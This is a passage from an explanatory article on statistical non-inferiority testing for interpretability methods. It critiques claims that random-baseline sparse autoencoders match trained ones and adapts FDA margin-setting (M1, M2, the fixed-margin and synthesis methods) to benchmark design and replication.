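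- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.

The paper's abstract says that these baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability (autointerp), 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. This is a claim of parity without a margin. It also combines results from different baselines, as the scores for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show (averages over three seeds):

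| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for causal editing came from the soft-frozen one. Neither baseline did well on both tasks. Compared with the trained SAE, the soft-frozen decoder was significantly worse at probing, and the frozen decoder was far worse at causal editing.

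We can use the paper's means and standard deviations to calculate 95% intervals for how much the score drops when a baseline replaces the trained SAE. For the frozen decoder on probing, the drop is 0.03, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.08. Guessing would score 0.50, so a drop of 0.08 would be more than a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. For the soft-frozen decoder on causal editing, the interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.09. Neither interval shows that the baseline matches the trained SAE to within a few hundredths. For the frozen decoder on causal editing, the interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.27, which rules out equality.

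The paper's own significance tests also mostly favour the trained SAEs. The tests covered two designs, three places in two models and five versions of the baselines, giving 30 comparisons for each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing. The remaining differences were not significant, but with three seeds that is weak evidence that the baselines match the trained SAE.

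Interpretability scores also depend on the baseline. In a single run on 200 latents, the soft-frozen version of BatchTopK scored 0.88 and the trained version scored 0.90. But only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

### How much the soft-frozen baseline can learn

The soft-frozen decoder did best on several measures, but it is not a true placebo because it can still learn a lot. The paper argues that the decoder's directions stay too close to random to represent real features. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 latents can point exactly along a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent can still point partly along it. A random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, so a latent can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and also reach a similarity of 0.6 with the feature,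 since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

The same formula gives the largest similarity that stricter limits allow. The team tried two such limits, and the fully frozen decoder is the last case in the series.

| Required similarity to random start | Largest possible similarity to a feature | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
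| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

(The frozen decoder here has directions spread evenly over the space. The one in the earlier table, which scored 0.692 and 0.554, has random directions drawn to resemble the spread of real activations, so even its directions carry some information about the data.)

In medicine, investigators get similar information by testing several doses of a drug. Here the causal-editing score falls as the directions are allowed to learn less, and most of the drop comes when they can't learn at all. The differences between the less strict limits are within the noise. So at this layer, the causal-editing score distinguishes learned directions from random ones, but an SAE can score well without learning them exactly. The score for probing with one latent doesn't follow this pattern. The fully frozen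 decoder scored slightly higher than the soft-frozen ones, so within this range the probing score is weak evidence of how well the SAE learned its directions.

The FDA notes that a skin cream without the drug can itself help the skin, so comparing the medicated cream with it measures only what the drug adds. Similarly, comparing an SAE with the soft-frozen decoder measures only what the SAE gains from full freedom to choose its directions.

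A benchmark can also separate working methods from useless ones on some metrics but not others. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, one frozen-decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B seems to have failed completely. It explained none of the variance, and its probing score was 0.500, which is chance. But on causal editing it scored 0.485, only 0.042 below the fully trained SAE's 0.527. With a margin of 0.05, it could have passed as "no worse" on that metric.

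The causal-editing score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always leaves the others alone. At layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above that level, and the SAE with a frozen decoder only about 0.05 above it. At layer 19, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and every baseline scored between 0.491 and 0.509, so causal editing could hardly support any claim about SAEs at that layer.

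Despite these objections, a narrower version of the paper's general conclusion holds. A good score on these metrics is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, because SAEs with random parts can get much of the same score. But the results don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones.

### Randomising the model instead of the method

Another kind of null baseline leaves the interpretability method intact and randomises the model it is supposed to explain. Adebayo and colleagues used it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to test feature-attribution methods that highlight the pixels most important to an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, which should have completely changed any explanation of what it had learned. Some methods still produced maps that looked much the same. Those maps traced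 edges in the image, which are there whatever the classifier has learned.

Heap and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent for SAEs by training them on language models with random weights. The latents got autointerp scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real language models. Their descriptions could still be accurate, because a random model's activations depend on which words are in the text it receives, so a latent can respond to a particular word. A high autointerp score is therefore poor evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned in training.

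### An audit of the benchmarks

Frozen and randomised baselines test whether a metric can detect that something important is missing. Comparing two good SAEs requires a metric that can detect much smaller differences, and Chanin tested in several ways whether metrics can do this.

The simplest check was to score one fixed SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, so that any spread in the scores is noise in the metric. Chanin used a published SAE with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as reliably different. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. The multiplier from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom is 2.78, so the threshold is 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s.

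| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

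The threshold for TPP is almost as large as the score, so a single TPP comparison is nearly worthless. The other metrics vary less, but that doesn't show they can tell a good SAE from a bad one, because a benchmark that gave every SAE a score of 0.8 would have no noise either.

Chanin therefore also scored SAEs at many points during training. An SAE early in training is a degraded version of the finished one, so a good metric should score it lower. But TPP scores with N of 50 or more fell as training went on for all four SAEs tested. SCR scores fell for two of the four, even at the usual setting of N = 10. A group using these metrics could match a fully trained SAE's score by stopping training early.

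To see how well the metrics separate similar SAEs, Chanin trained four versions of one design that differed in a single setting, using three seeds for each, and scored them at nine points in training after a warm-up. For each metric, Chanin compared how much the scores varied between the four versions, between seeds of the same version, and from one point in training to the next.

| Metric | Between versions | Between training seeds | Between points in training |
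|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the share between versions exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only 7 of the 34 scores that Chanin checked passed this threshold: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL. For nine scores, each training seed produced a different winner. Chanin adds that this would happen about 38% of the time if the winners were random, so it only illustrates the problem.

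A low share between versions could also mean that the four SAEs were about equally good. They ranked in the same order on reconstruction for every seed, so they differed in some way, but nobody knows whether they differed in what probing or SCR is meant to measure. A paper that compared two of them on most of these metrics would probably have found no significant difference, even if one was better.

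### Testing the metrics against known answers

Chanin also tested three kinds of metric on artificial data with 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies. The 35 trained SAEs in the test covered five designs and had 4,096 latents each. For each metric, Chanin calculated the rank correlation between the SAEs' scores and how closely their directions matched the true features.

Sparse probing did fairly well. With k = 16, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.87 for concepts built from at least one feature the SAEs could be expected to learn. It was close to zero or slightly negative, as it should be, for concepts built only from features too rare for them to learn. But on the easiest tasks, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A benchmark this saturated would give very narrow intervals around zero for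 SAEs that differ considerably.

TPP scores had almost no correlation with true quality at the usual setting (−0.03). For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with N = 10 but −0.64 with N = 500, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores at N = 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose directions were true features and whose activations were exactly right. Even with N = 10, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

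The artificial data may not resemble a real model closely enough for the results to be conclusive. When Chanin made features fire more often or vary more in strength, sparse probing began to give better SAEs higher scores even on single features that the SAEs should not have learned. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not test them on artificial data.

Another experiment used two deliberately broken versions of a real SAE. In one, Chanin shuffled the decoder, so that each latent was active at the right times but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The other was a random SAE, adjusted only so that the usual number of latents were active. The scores are averages of three evaluations, some of which used less data than usual.

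| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The random SAE scored clearly lower than the original on all six metrics. The two probing metrics and autointerp could not detect the shuffled decoder because they use only the encoder. By these three metrics, an SAE with a useless decoder is non-inferior to the original at almost any margin. These metrics can support a claim about detecting concepts but not one about steering a model, because steering uses the decoder's directions.

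SCR detected both broken SAEs, but it ranked a perfect SAE below many imperfect ones. So a metric can distinguish a working method from a useless one and still be unreliable for comparing two working methods.

Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction, both kinds of probing, autointerp and RAVEL's combined score, and advises against SCR, TPP and RAVEL's two component scores. After reconstruction, sae-probes was the most reliable metric, probably because it uses many more datasets and tunes its classifiers better. But the recommendation is mostly about consistency. Reconstruction separated the SAEs most clearly in this audit, yet it also gave four designs the same score when one had recovered about five times as many features as the others.

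### Testing the benchmark first

Researchers who want to claim parity should test the benchmark before they score the new method on it. They need at least two controls besides the comparator.

One check is a null baseline, and what to randomise depends on the claim. If the claim is that an SAE's learned directions matter, the baseline should have random directions. If the claim is that the SAE reveals what a model learned in training, the baseline should be the same SAE method applied to a model with random weights. A fully random SAE takes almost no compute, but it is the easiest baseline to beat. Training a frozen baseline takes about as long as training an ordinary SAE, which in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* was about 12 hours on one GPU.

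The other control is a version of the comparator degraded enough that users would clearly find the loss in performance unacceptable. It could be an SAE from early in training, or one with some of its directions replaced by random ones. Researchers should use the real task or data with known features to decide how much to degrade it, since the benchmark's own score is what they are testing. Testing several levels of degradation is better than testing one, because it shows how small a loss the benchmark can detect.

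The benchmark passes if it shows that both controls are worse than the comparator by more than the margin, M. This requires the lower end of the 95% interval for each difference to be above M. The table applies this rule to three invented benchmarks with a margin of 3 points.

| Benchmark | Comparator minus null baseline | Comparator minus degraded method | Can it support a claim of parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
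| Sensitive | 19 (17.5 to 20.5) | 6 (4.5 to 7.5) | Yes |
| Saturated | 19 (17.5 to 20.5) | 1 (−0.5 to 2.5) | No, the degraded method would pass as non-inferior |
| Insensitive | 2 (0.5 to 3.5) | 1 (−0.5 to 2.5) | No, and the null baseline may be within the margin too |

A null baseline alone is not enough. For example, the saturated benchmark easily separates a trained SAE from a random one, but it does not detect a loss that users would care about.

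Researchers should choose the controls and the rule in advance, so that they can't keep only the benchmarks on which the new method happens to do well. The European Medicines Agency asks the same of companies when they plan how to assess a trial's assay sensitivity. Researchers should also repeat the check for each model and layer, since causal editing distinguished the trained SAE from the frozen decoder at one layer of Gemma but barely did so at another.

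A benchmark that fails this check can still give an informative result if the new method beats the null baseline. For illnesses where standard drugs often fail to beat a placebo, the FDA holds that a trial can be interpreted only if it finds the new drug superior. Similarly, if a new SAE clearly beats a random one, this shows that the new SAE does something, even if the benchmark is too insensitive to show that it is no worse than the standard SAE.

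## Setting the margin

The SAE example has used a margin of 3 points with no reason given. Whether that is strict or generous depends on how far the standard SAE outperforms a null baseline and how much of that lead its users need.

### M1 and M2

The FDA sets a margin with two quantities. M1 is the whole effect that investigators assume the active control has in the new trial, which they estimate from data. M2 is the largest acceptable loss of that effect, which is a matter of judgement. In interpretability, M1 is the existing method's advantage over a null baseline, reduced to allow for uncertainty.

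M2 may never exceed M1. Suppose that people using the standard SAE find 60 faults in a collection of datasets, and people who read random samples without an SAE find 50. A team works out that a new SAE would save enough time to make up for finding 15 fewer faults than the standard one. With a margin of 15, an SAE that finds 46 faults could pass, even though people find more by reading random samples. The FDA applies the rule even where doctors might reasonably consider a larger loss unimportant, because a drug that has no effect could pass if the margin were larger than M1. A team willing to find 15 fewer faults should read random samples instead, since that requires no SAE.

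The retained fraction, 1 − M/M1, is the share of the comparator's advantage that a margin M protects. In one of the earlier invented three-arm outcomes, the standard SAE beat the random one by 19 points, with an interval from 17.5 to 20.5. If M1 is the lower end of that interval, a margin of 3 retains at least 83% of the advantage. In the other outcome, the lead was 2 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5. M1 is then 0.5, so a margin of 3 is too large to be admissible.

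In drug trials, the FDA is very strict about ruling out a loss of M1, but it allows some flexibility if the interval ends slightly above M2 and well below M1. For the outcome with an M1 of 17.5, an interval ending at 3.2 would miss the margin of 3, but the new SAE would still clearly beat the random one. Users could reasonably disagree about whether to adopt it.

### A margin from earlier trials

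The FDA's evaluation of reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, shows how the calculation works. The comparator was streptokinase, an older drug for the same purpose.

1. Pooling all the placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase gave an estimated reduction in the death rate of 2.6 percentage points.
2. The lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1 points, and this became M1.
3. On clinical grounds, a new drug had to keep at least half of the benefit. Half of 2.1 is 1.05 points, which became M2.
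4. The reteplase trial, called INJECT, had to rule out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

Streptokinase saves about 26 lives per 1,000 patients, and probably at least 21. Switching to reteplase could mean at most 10 or 11 more deaths per 1,000. Starting from the estimate of 2.6 points would have given a looser margin of 1.3, but the earlier trials might have overestimated the benefit.

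This is the fixed-margin method, also called the 95%–95% method because it uses one 95% interval for the old drug's effect and another for the new drug's loss. Write H for the earlier estimate of C − P and SE_H for its standard error. Write D for the estimate of C − T in the new trial and SE_N for its standard error. To show that the new drug has any effect, the upper end of the interval for the loss must be below M1:

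D + 1.96 SE_N < H − 1.96 SE_H

This can be rearranged as

H − D > 1.96 (SE_H + SE_N)

The left-hand side is an indirect estimate of T − P, the new drug's advantage over placebo. The synthesis method tests the same quantity, but combines the two standard errors in the usual way for independent estimates:

H − D > 1.96 √(SE_H² + SE_N²)

Multiplying H and SE_H by 1 − f turns either formula into a test of whether the new drug retains a fraction f of the old one's effect.

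The fixed-margin method is harder to pass because the sum of two standard errors is always larger than the square root of their summed squares. The table uses the streptokinase figures and an invented new trial with an SE_N of 0.4. For streptokinase, SE_H is about 0.26 if 2.1 is the lower end of a two-sided interval.

| What the trial must show | Largest estimated loss that passes, fixed margin | Largest estimated loss that passes, synthesis |
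|---|---|---|
| The new drug has some effect | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| It keeps at least half of the old drug's effect | 0.27 | 0.48 |

In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI (2025), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to the prominence of M1. It called M1 "simply a nuisance parameter", meaning a quantity that matters only for working out another one. The risk that matters is declaring a useless drug effective, and either method can control it.

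The methods differ more when something has changed since the earlier trials. Suppose both standard errors are 0.26 and the new drug is useless. If streptokinase still works as well as it did, the drug passes 2.5% of the time under the synthesis method and 0.3% under the fixed-margin method. If the benefit of streptokinase has shrunk from 2.6 points to 2.3, those figures rise to about 13% and 2.6%. The FDA therefore regards the fixed-margin method's extra strictness as a useful allowance when testing whether the new drug works at all. To test whether the drug keeps enough of the effect, the FDA accepts the synthesis method and may recommend it, provided that investigators justify assuming that the effect is unchanged and allow for departures from that assumption where needed.

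### The constancy assumption

Both methods rely on the constancy assumption, that the comparator's advantage over placebo in earlier trials still holds in the new one. This assumption can fail even if the drug still prevents the same share of deaths. Suppose that 13% of patients once died without treatment and the old drug prevented one death in five, a benefit of 2.6 percentage points. If better general care halves the death rate to 6.5%, the benefit falls to 1.3 points. A margin of 1.05 points would then allow the new drug to lose 81% of the benefit. For this reason, the FDA notes that relative measures of benefit may be more stable than absolute ones when the underlying risk varies.

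The European Medicines Agency asks investigators to set a stricter margin if they expect the assumption to fail somewhat. It adds that a margin fixed in advance may no longer be appropriate if the comparator performs differently than they assumed.

The comparator's advantage can differ a lot between two layers of the same model. The table shows how much a trained BatchTopK SAE outperformed the same design with a frozen random decoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

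| Where | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.029 | 0.166 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.076 | 0.019 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.077 | 0.042 |

The lower end of the 95% interval for causal editing at layer 12 is about 0.066, and half of that gives a margin of 0.033. A group that used this margin at layer 19 would accept a loss larger than the trained SAE's whole estimated advantage there. For probing, a margin set at layer 12 would be too small at layer 19.

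If researchers rerun the null baseline in the new experiment, they mostly no longer need the assumption, because they measure C − N on the same model, layer, data and scoring code as C − T. They can also test whether the new method has any effect by comparing it directly with the null baseline, without M1 or either of the methods above.

They can also test the retained fraction directly. The new method keeps more than a fraction f of the comparator's advantage if T − N is larger than f × (C − N), which is the same as

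T − fC − (1 − f)N > 0

If the three groups of runs are independent, the standard error of the left-hand side is

√(SE_T² + f² SE_C² + (1 − f)² SE_N²)

where each term is now the standard error of one method's mean score. The synthesis formula would be wrong here, because the same comparator runs enter both C − N and C − T.

In the invented three-arm experiment, the standard SAE scored 79 and the cheaper one 78. If the random SAE scored 60 and f = 0.5, the left-hand side is 78 − 39.5 − 30 = 8.5, with an interval from 7.2 to 9.8. The whole interval is above 0, so the cheaper SAE keeps more than half of the standard SAE's advantage over the random one. If the random SAE had scored 77 instead, the left-hand side would be 0, with an interval from −1.3 to 1.3, and the claim would fail.

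In this design, researchers can fix the fraction in advance, but they can't know the margin in points until they see the results. If they prefer a margin in points, they can estimate M1 from separate pilot runs. Either way, they still rely partly on constancy, because users will apply the method to untested models.

### A worked margin for probing

In probing with one latent at layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the frozen decoder 0.69 (both rounded). Setting a margin also requires a measure of noise. One candidate is the standard deviation of 0.009 that Chanin found by repeatedly scoring one fixed SAE on the same kind of task. The calculation below is an illustration, since it combines results from two papers that used different SAEs.

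With three runs of each SAE and a standard deviation of 0.009, the standard error of the difference is 0.009 × √(2/3), or about 0.007. Multiplying this by 2.78, from the t distribution, gives a 95% interval of about 0.02 either side of the estimated advantage of 0.03. M1, the lower end of that interval, is about 0.01, and retaining half of it gives a margin of about 0.005. The smallest reliable difference between two single scores is 0.035, which is seven times the margin and larger than the whole estimated advantage.

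But this calculation understates the uncertainty, because Chanin repeated only the evaluation, so 0.009 leaves out the differences between SAEs trained with different seeds. An appendix to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives standard deviations over three seeds of 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the frozen decoder, although it does not specify whether the SAEs were retrained for each seed or only re-evaluated. These figures give the interval calculated earlier for the advantage, about −0.02 to 0.08. Its lower end is below zero, so there is no M1 and these runs cannot justify a margin. The same calculation at layer 19 gives an M1 of about 0.011, and so a margin of about 0.005.

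The answer also depends on which null baseline replaces the placebo. The table repeats the layer 12 calculation with others from the same appendix.

| Null baseline | Its score | Trained SAE's advantage | M1 (lower end of the 95% interval) | Half of M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.221 | 0.156 | 0.078 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.083 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Frozen decoder, directions spread evenly | 0.669 | 0.052 | −0.004 | None |
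| Frozen decoder, directions resembling real activations | 0.692 | 0.029 | −0.025 | None |

With guessing as the placebo, the margin would be 0.078, which is wide enough that an SAE with random directions could pass. The frozen decoder in the last row has an estimated loss of 0.029, and its interval ends at 0.083, just above the margin. With one more seed of each SAE and the same averages and spread, it would have passed as "no worse" than the trained SAE.

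Guessing is the right placebo if the claim is only that a classifier built on one latent carries some information about the concept, but not if the claim is about the SAE's learned directions. The FDA forbids investigators to search through several outcomes for the one on which the old drug had the largest effect, because that would overestimate M1. Choosing the weakest of several null baselines would also overestimate M1.

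A null baseline can also be weak by accident. On Llama, a failed frozen decoder for the JumpReLU design scored 0.500, while the trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.798. A margin of half the lower bound on that gap would be about 0.11. But a second frozen decoder for the same design, with evenly spread directions, trained normally and scored 0.685, only 0.113 below the trained SAE. That margin would therefore have allowed a new method to lose nearly all of the trained SAE's advantage over a working baseline. Researchers should check that a null baseline failed because of what they removed, not because its training went wrong.

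### How machine-learning papers choose a margin

Few papers state a margin, so there is still no convention for setting one, and recent papers have justified theirs in quite different ways. A margin can be based on a known gain, the consequences of errors, the resolution of the measurement, or the noise between runs.

The medical approach sets the margin as a share of a known gain. It can also help judge a margin that was chosen another way. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten kinds of model that predict from survey answers whether someone has had a heart attack. It tested whether a "glass-box" model, whose workings people can read directly, was as good as the others, using a margin of 0.005 AUC fixed in advance. After two survey items that gave away the answer were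 removed, the glass-box model was non-inferior to all nine alternatives. It also had a separate advantage in speed, scoring 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the best model took about 19 minutes.

All ten models had average scores between 0.8395 and 0.8440, a range narrower than the margin. The best model beat plain logistic regression by only 0.0035. So if logistic regression is the null baseline, the margin is larger than M1, and the test cannot show that the glass-box model keeps any of the complex models' advantage. The narrow range supports Bin Tareaf and colleagues' broader conclusion that model choice hardly matters with these data, but it does so because the complex models had almost no advantage for a glass-box model to lose.

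Users can instead estimate what each lost point would cost them on the real task and set the margin where the total cost equals the saving. This is the closest match to M2, but it requires knowing what the scores are worth. Brom and Weigang registered a margin of 2 accuracy points for their experiments on text with typing errors. Their comparison of Laya with Jev also expressed the result as the amount of labeling work required. Laya needed 250 to 8,000 labels to become non-inferior, which would take a specialist about 4 to 133 hours at one minute per label. Readers can weigh those hours against the price of the commercial model more easily than they can weigh a difference in accuracy.

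Another approach is to set the margin at the smallest difference the experiment could detect. For two single scores on probing with one latent, that would be 0.035, which is more than the trained SAE's entire lead over the frozen decoder. Such a margin repeats the error of treating "no significant difference" as "no difference". It is better to report that the experiment failed to detect a difference. *Learned but Not Read* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict where people look in an image, reporting that its paired comparisons "detect no additional gain" from a more thorough training method. Readers then need the interval to know how large a gain is still possible.

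### Why noise is a poor basis

Some researchers set the margin from the variation between repeated runs. In *Operon-S1*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a small, fast model to an AI agent for biology to take over routine decisions, such as when to stop. They wanted to show that this lowered the agent's costs without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. They planned five runs of the original agent on each benchmark to see how much its score varied, but some benchmarks had fewer.

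On SeqQA, a benchmark of 600 questions, two runs of the original agent happened to agree closely, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The resulting margin was 0.0023, or less than two questions. On BixBench, which has 50 tasks, the margin was 0.028, about twelve times as large, though nothing suggests that users of the agent care twelve times as much about accuracy on SeqQA as on BixBench. A third benchmark had only one run of the original agent, so it had no margin.

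Two runs also give a very imprecise estimate of noise. If scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from two values extends from about half to 32 times the estimate. Another pair of runs could have given a margin several times as large.

A bigger problem is that such a margin rewards imprecise measurement. Let s be the standard deviation between training runs, and suppose a group sets its margin at 2s and trains each method ten times. The standard error of the difference is s × √(2/10), and the multiplier from the t distribution is 2.10, so the new method passes if

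D + 0.94s < 2s, or D < 1.06s

The allowed loss grows in proportion to the noise. The table shows what happens to a method whose true loss is 3 points.

| Standard deviation between runs | Margin | Largest estimated loss that passes | Chance that the method passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | Almost none |
| 3 | 6 | 3.2 | About 54% |
| 6 | 12 | 6.4 | About 87% |

With a fixed margin of 3 points, the same method would pass at most 2.5% of the time, no matter how noisy the benchmark was. Under the noise-based rule, a group could improve its method's chances of passing by using fewer test questions or a less consistent judge.

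Noise between seeds should determine how many runs an experiment needs, not how much loss is acceptable. There is a reasonable argument for basing the margin on noise, since someone who trains a single SAE may gain or lose 3 points through the choice of seed alone, and an average loss of 1 point might seem too small to matter. But the seed is as likely to help as to harm, and users can train several SAEs and keep the one that does best on validation data. A worse method lowers the scores of all those SAEs.

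### Verdicts or bounds

People often object that any margin is arbitrary. M1 is based on data, but the choice to protect half of it is not, and another group could choose two-thirds. Drug companies made the same complaint about the 2010 draft guidance. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, one of their main concerns was that the draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively". The final guidance did not include a new definition.

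No calculation can determine how much quality a user should give up for a tenfold saving in compute, so setting the margin takes judgement. Leaving the margin out doesn't avoid that judgement. A group that writes "on par" after seeing a loss of 4 points has decided that 4 points is acceptable, and readers can't tell whether it would have said the same about 6. Readers can at least criticise a margin stated in advance, and requiring it to be below M1 rules out the worst choices.

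Another response is to let the data determine the number. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal activations. Eight models answered questions about this, sometimes after a real change and sometimes after a sham in which nothing had changed. In 11,216 paired trials with two of these models, the reports distinguished real changes from shams with an AUC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Instead of choosing a margin, Ferrara ran the equivalence test backwards and reported "the tightest margin the data support". For an estimate above chance, this is

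(estimated AUC − 0.5) + z × SE

where z is the cut-off for the chosen error rate. The result was below 0.15 percentage points of AUC. A model that Ferrara had trained specifically to report such changes scored close to 1.0 on the same test, or almost 50 points above chance, so the bound is very small compared with what a capable model can achieve.

Any non-inferiority test can be inverted in the same way, because the tightest margin a method would have passed is the upper end of its interval. The five-run SAE experiment at the start had an interval from −1.7 to 9.7, so it ruled out losses of more than 9.7 points, regardless of anyone's choice of margin. Readers who can tolerate a 10-point loss could therefore use the result, but those who can tolerate only 3 points could not.

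Any experiment supports equivalence at some margin if the margin is wide enough, so passing at the tightest margin the data support does not establish equivalence. A group that found this margin to be 10 points and then wrote "the methods are equivalent within 10 points" would be choosing the margin to fit the result. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, therefore call such numbers "exclusion bounds" and do not treat them as declarations of equivalence. They studied how scores change when a newer version of a language model takes over rating research proposals. Among other things, they asked whether the versions would agree better if both received the same facts about each proposal.

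Zhang and Yang found that the facts reduced the gap between versions by 0.060 standard deviations, and they could rule out an effect of 0.143 or more. The gap was about 0.3, so the facts did not come close to removing it. But the bound is nearly half the gap, so it would be wrong to say that the facts made no difference. In another test, on only 33 proposals, the bound was 0.427. They consider this too wide to defend as a negligible effect and read the result as inconclusive.

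A small bound can also be misleading if the measurement is insensitive. In Ferrara's study, one of the two models behind the bound gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, so its AUC was exactly 0.5 with no variation, however much information the model had. Its stated confidence did distinguish real changes from shams, with an AUC of 0.647. The bound of 0.15 points therefore applies only to the models' yes-or-no reports.

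A group can both report a bound and test against a margin, since both use the same interval. The interval shows which losses the experiment has ruled out. To call the method "no worse", the group also needs to have stated beforehand which losses would matter.

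## Counting runs, datasets and models

A margin of 0.005 for probing is useful only if an experiment can measure losses that small. Adding prompts is the easiest way to make an interpretability experiment bigger, but it reduces only one of several kinds of random variation, and often not the largest.

### What an interval covers

In the five-run example at the start, the standard SAEs scored between 74 and 84 and the cheaper ones between 70 and 80. Within each kind, only the training seed differed. If the group had trained one SAE of each kind, it could have measured anything from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 14, depending on the seeds. Scoring those two SAEs on thousands more prompts would have narrowed the interval around the measured difference. That would help someone choose which of the two to download, but it would give almost no evidence about which training method is better.

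| What researchers repeat | What the interval then covers |
|---|---|
| Prompts | These trained SAEs, on similar prompts |
| Evaluation seeds | These trained SAEs, on this benchmark |
| Training seeds | The training method, on this model and these datasets |
| Datasets | Similar tasks |
| Models | Similar models |

Pseudoreplication means counting related observations as independent ones. Krishnamachari gives the example of a network simulation that records the delays of a million packets in a single run. The run provides only one independent observation, because all the packets share the same seed and network. The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number and calculate the interval from those numbers.

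Papers should therefore state how many units they had at each level. *OSCC* (2026), a study of algorithms for games with hidden information, reports 5,120 groups of samples for each of five training seeds, and counts these as five training runs rather than 25,600. A confidence interval computed by resampling within one trained model applies only to that model.

Researchers can also calculate how much each kind of repetition would help. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) does this for two designs of game-playing agent by splitting the variance of their scores into four independent parts. With datasets in place of game maps, the variance of the average loss is

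σ²(seed)/S + σ²(dataset)/K + σ²(seed × dataset)/(S·K) + σ²(evaluation)/(S·K·E)

where S is the number of training seeds, K the number of datasets and E the number of times each SAE is scored on each dataset. The third part allows for a seed that does unusually well on some datasets. The table uses invented standard deviations of 2, 3, 2 and 4 points for the four parts.

| Training seeds | Datasets | Evaluations of each | Standard error of the loss |
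|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 0.6 |

Running a thousand evaluations of one pair of SAEs barely reduces the standard error, even though evaluation noise is the largest of the four parts. Using five seeds on 50 datasets reduces it much more, with a twentieth of the evaluations.

### The number of runs

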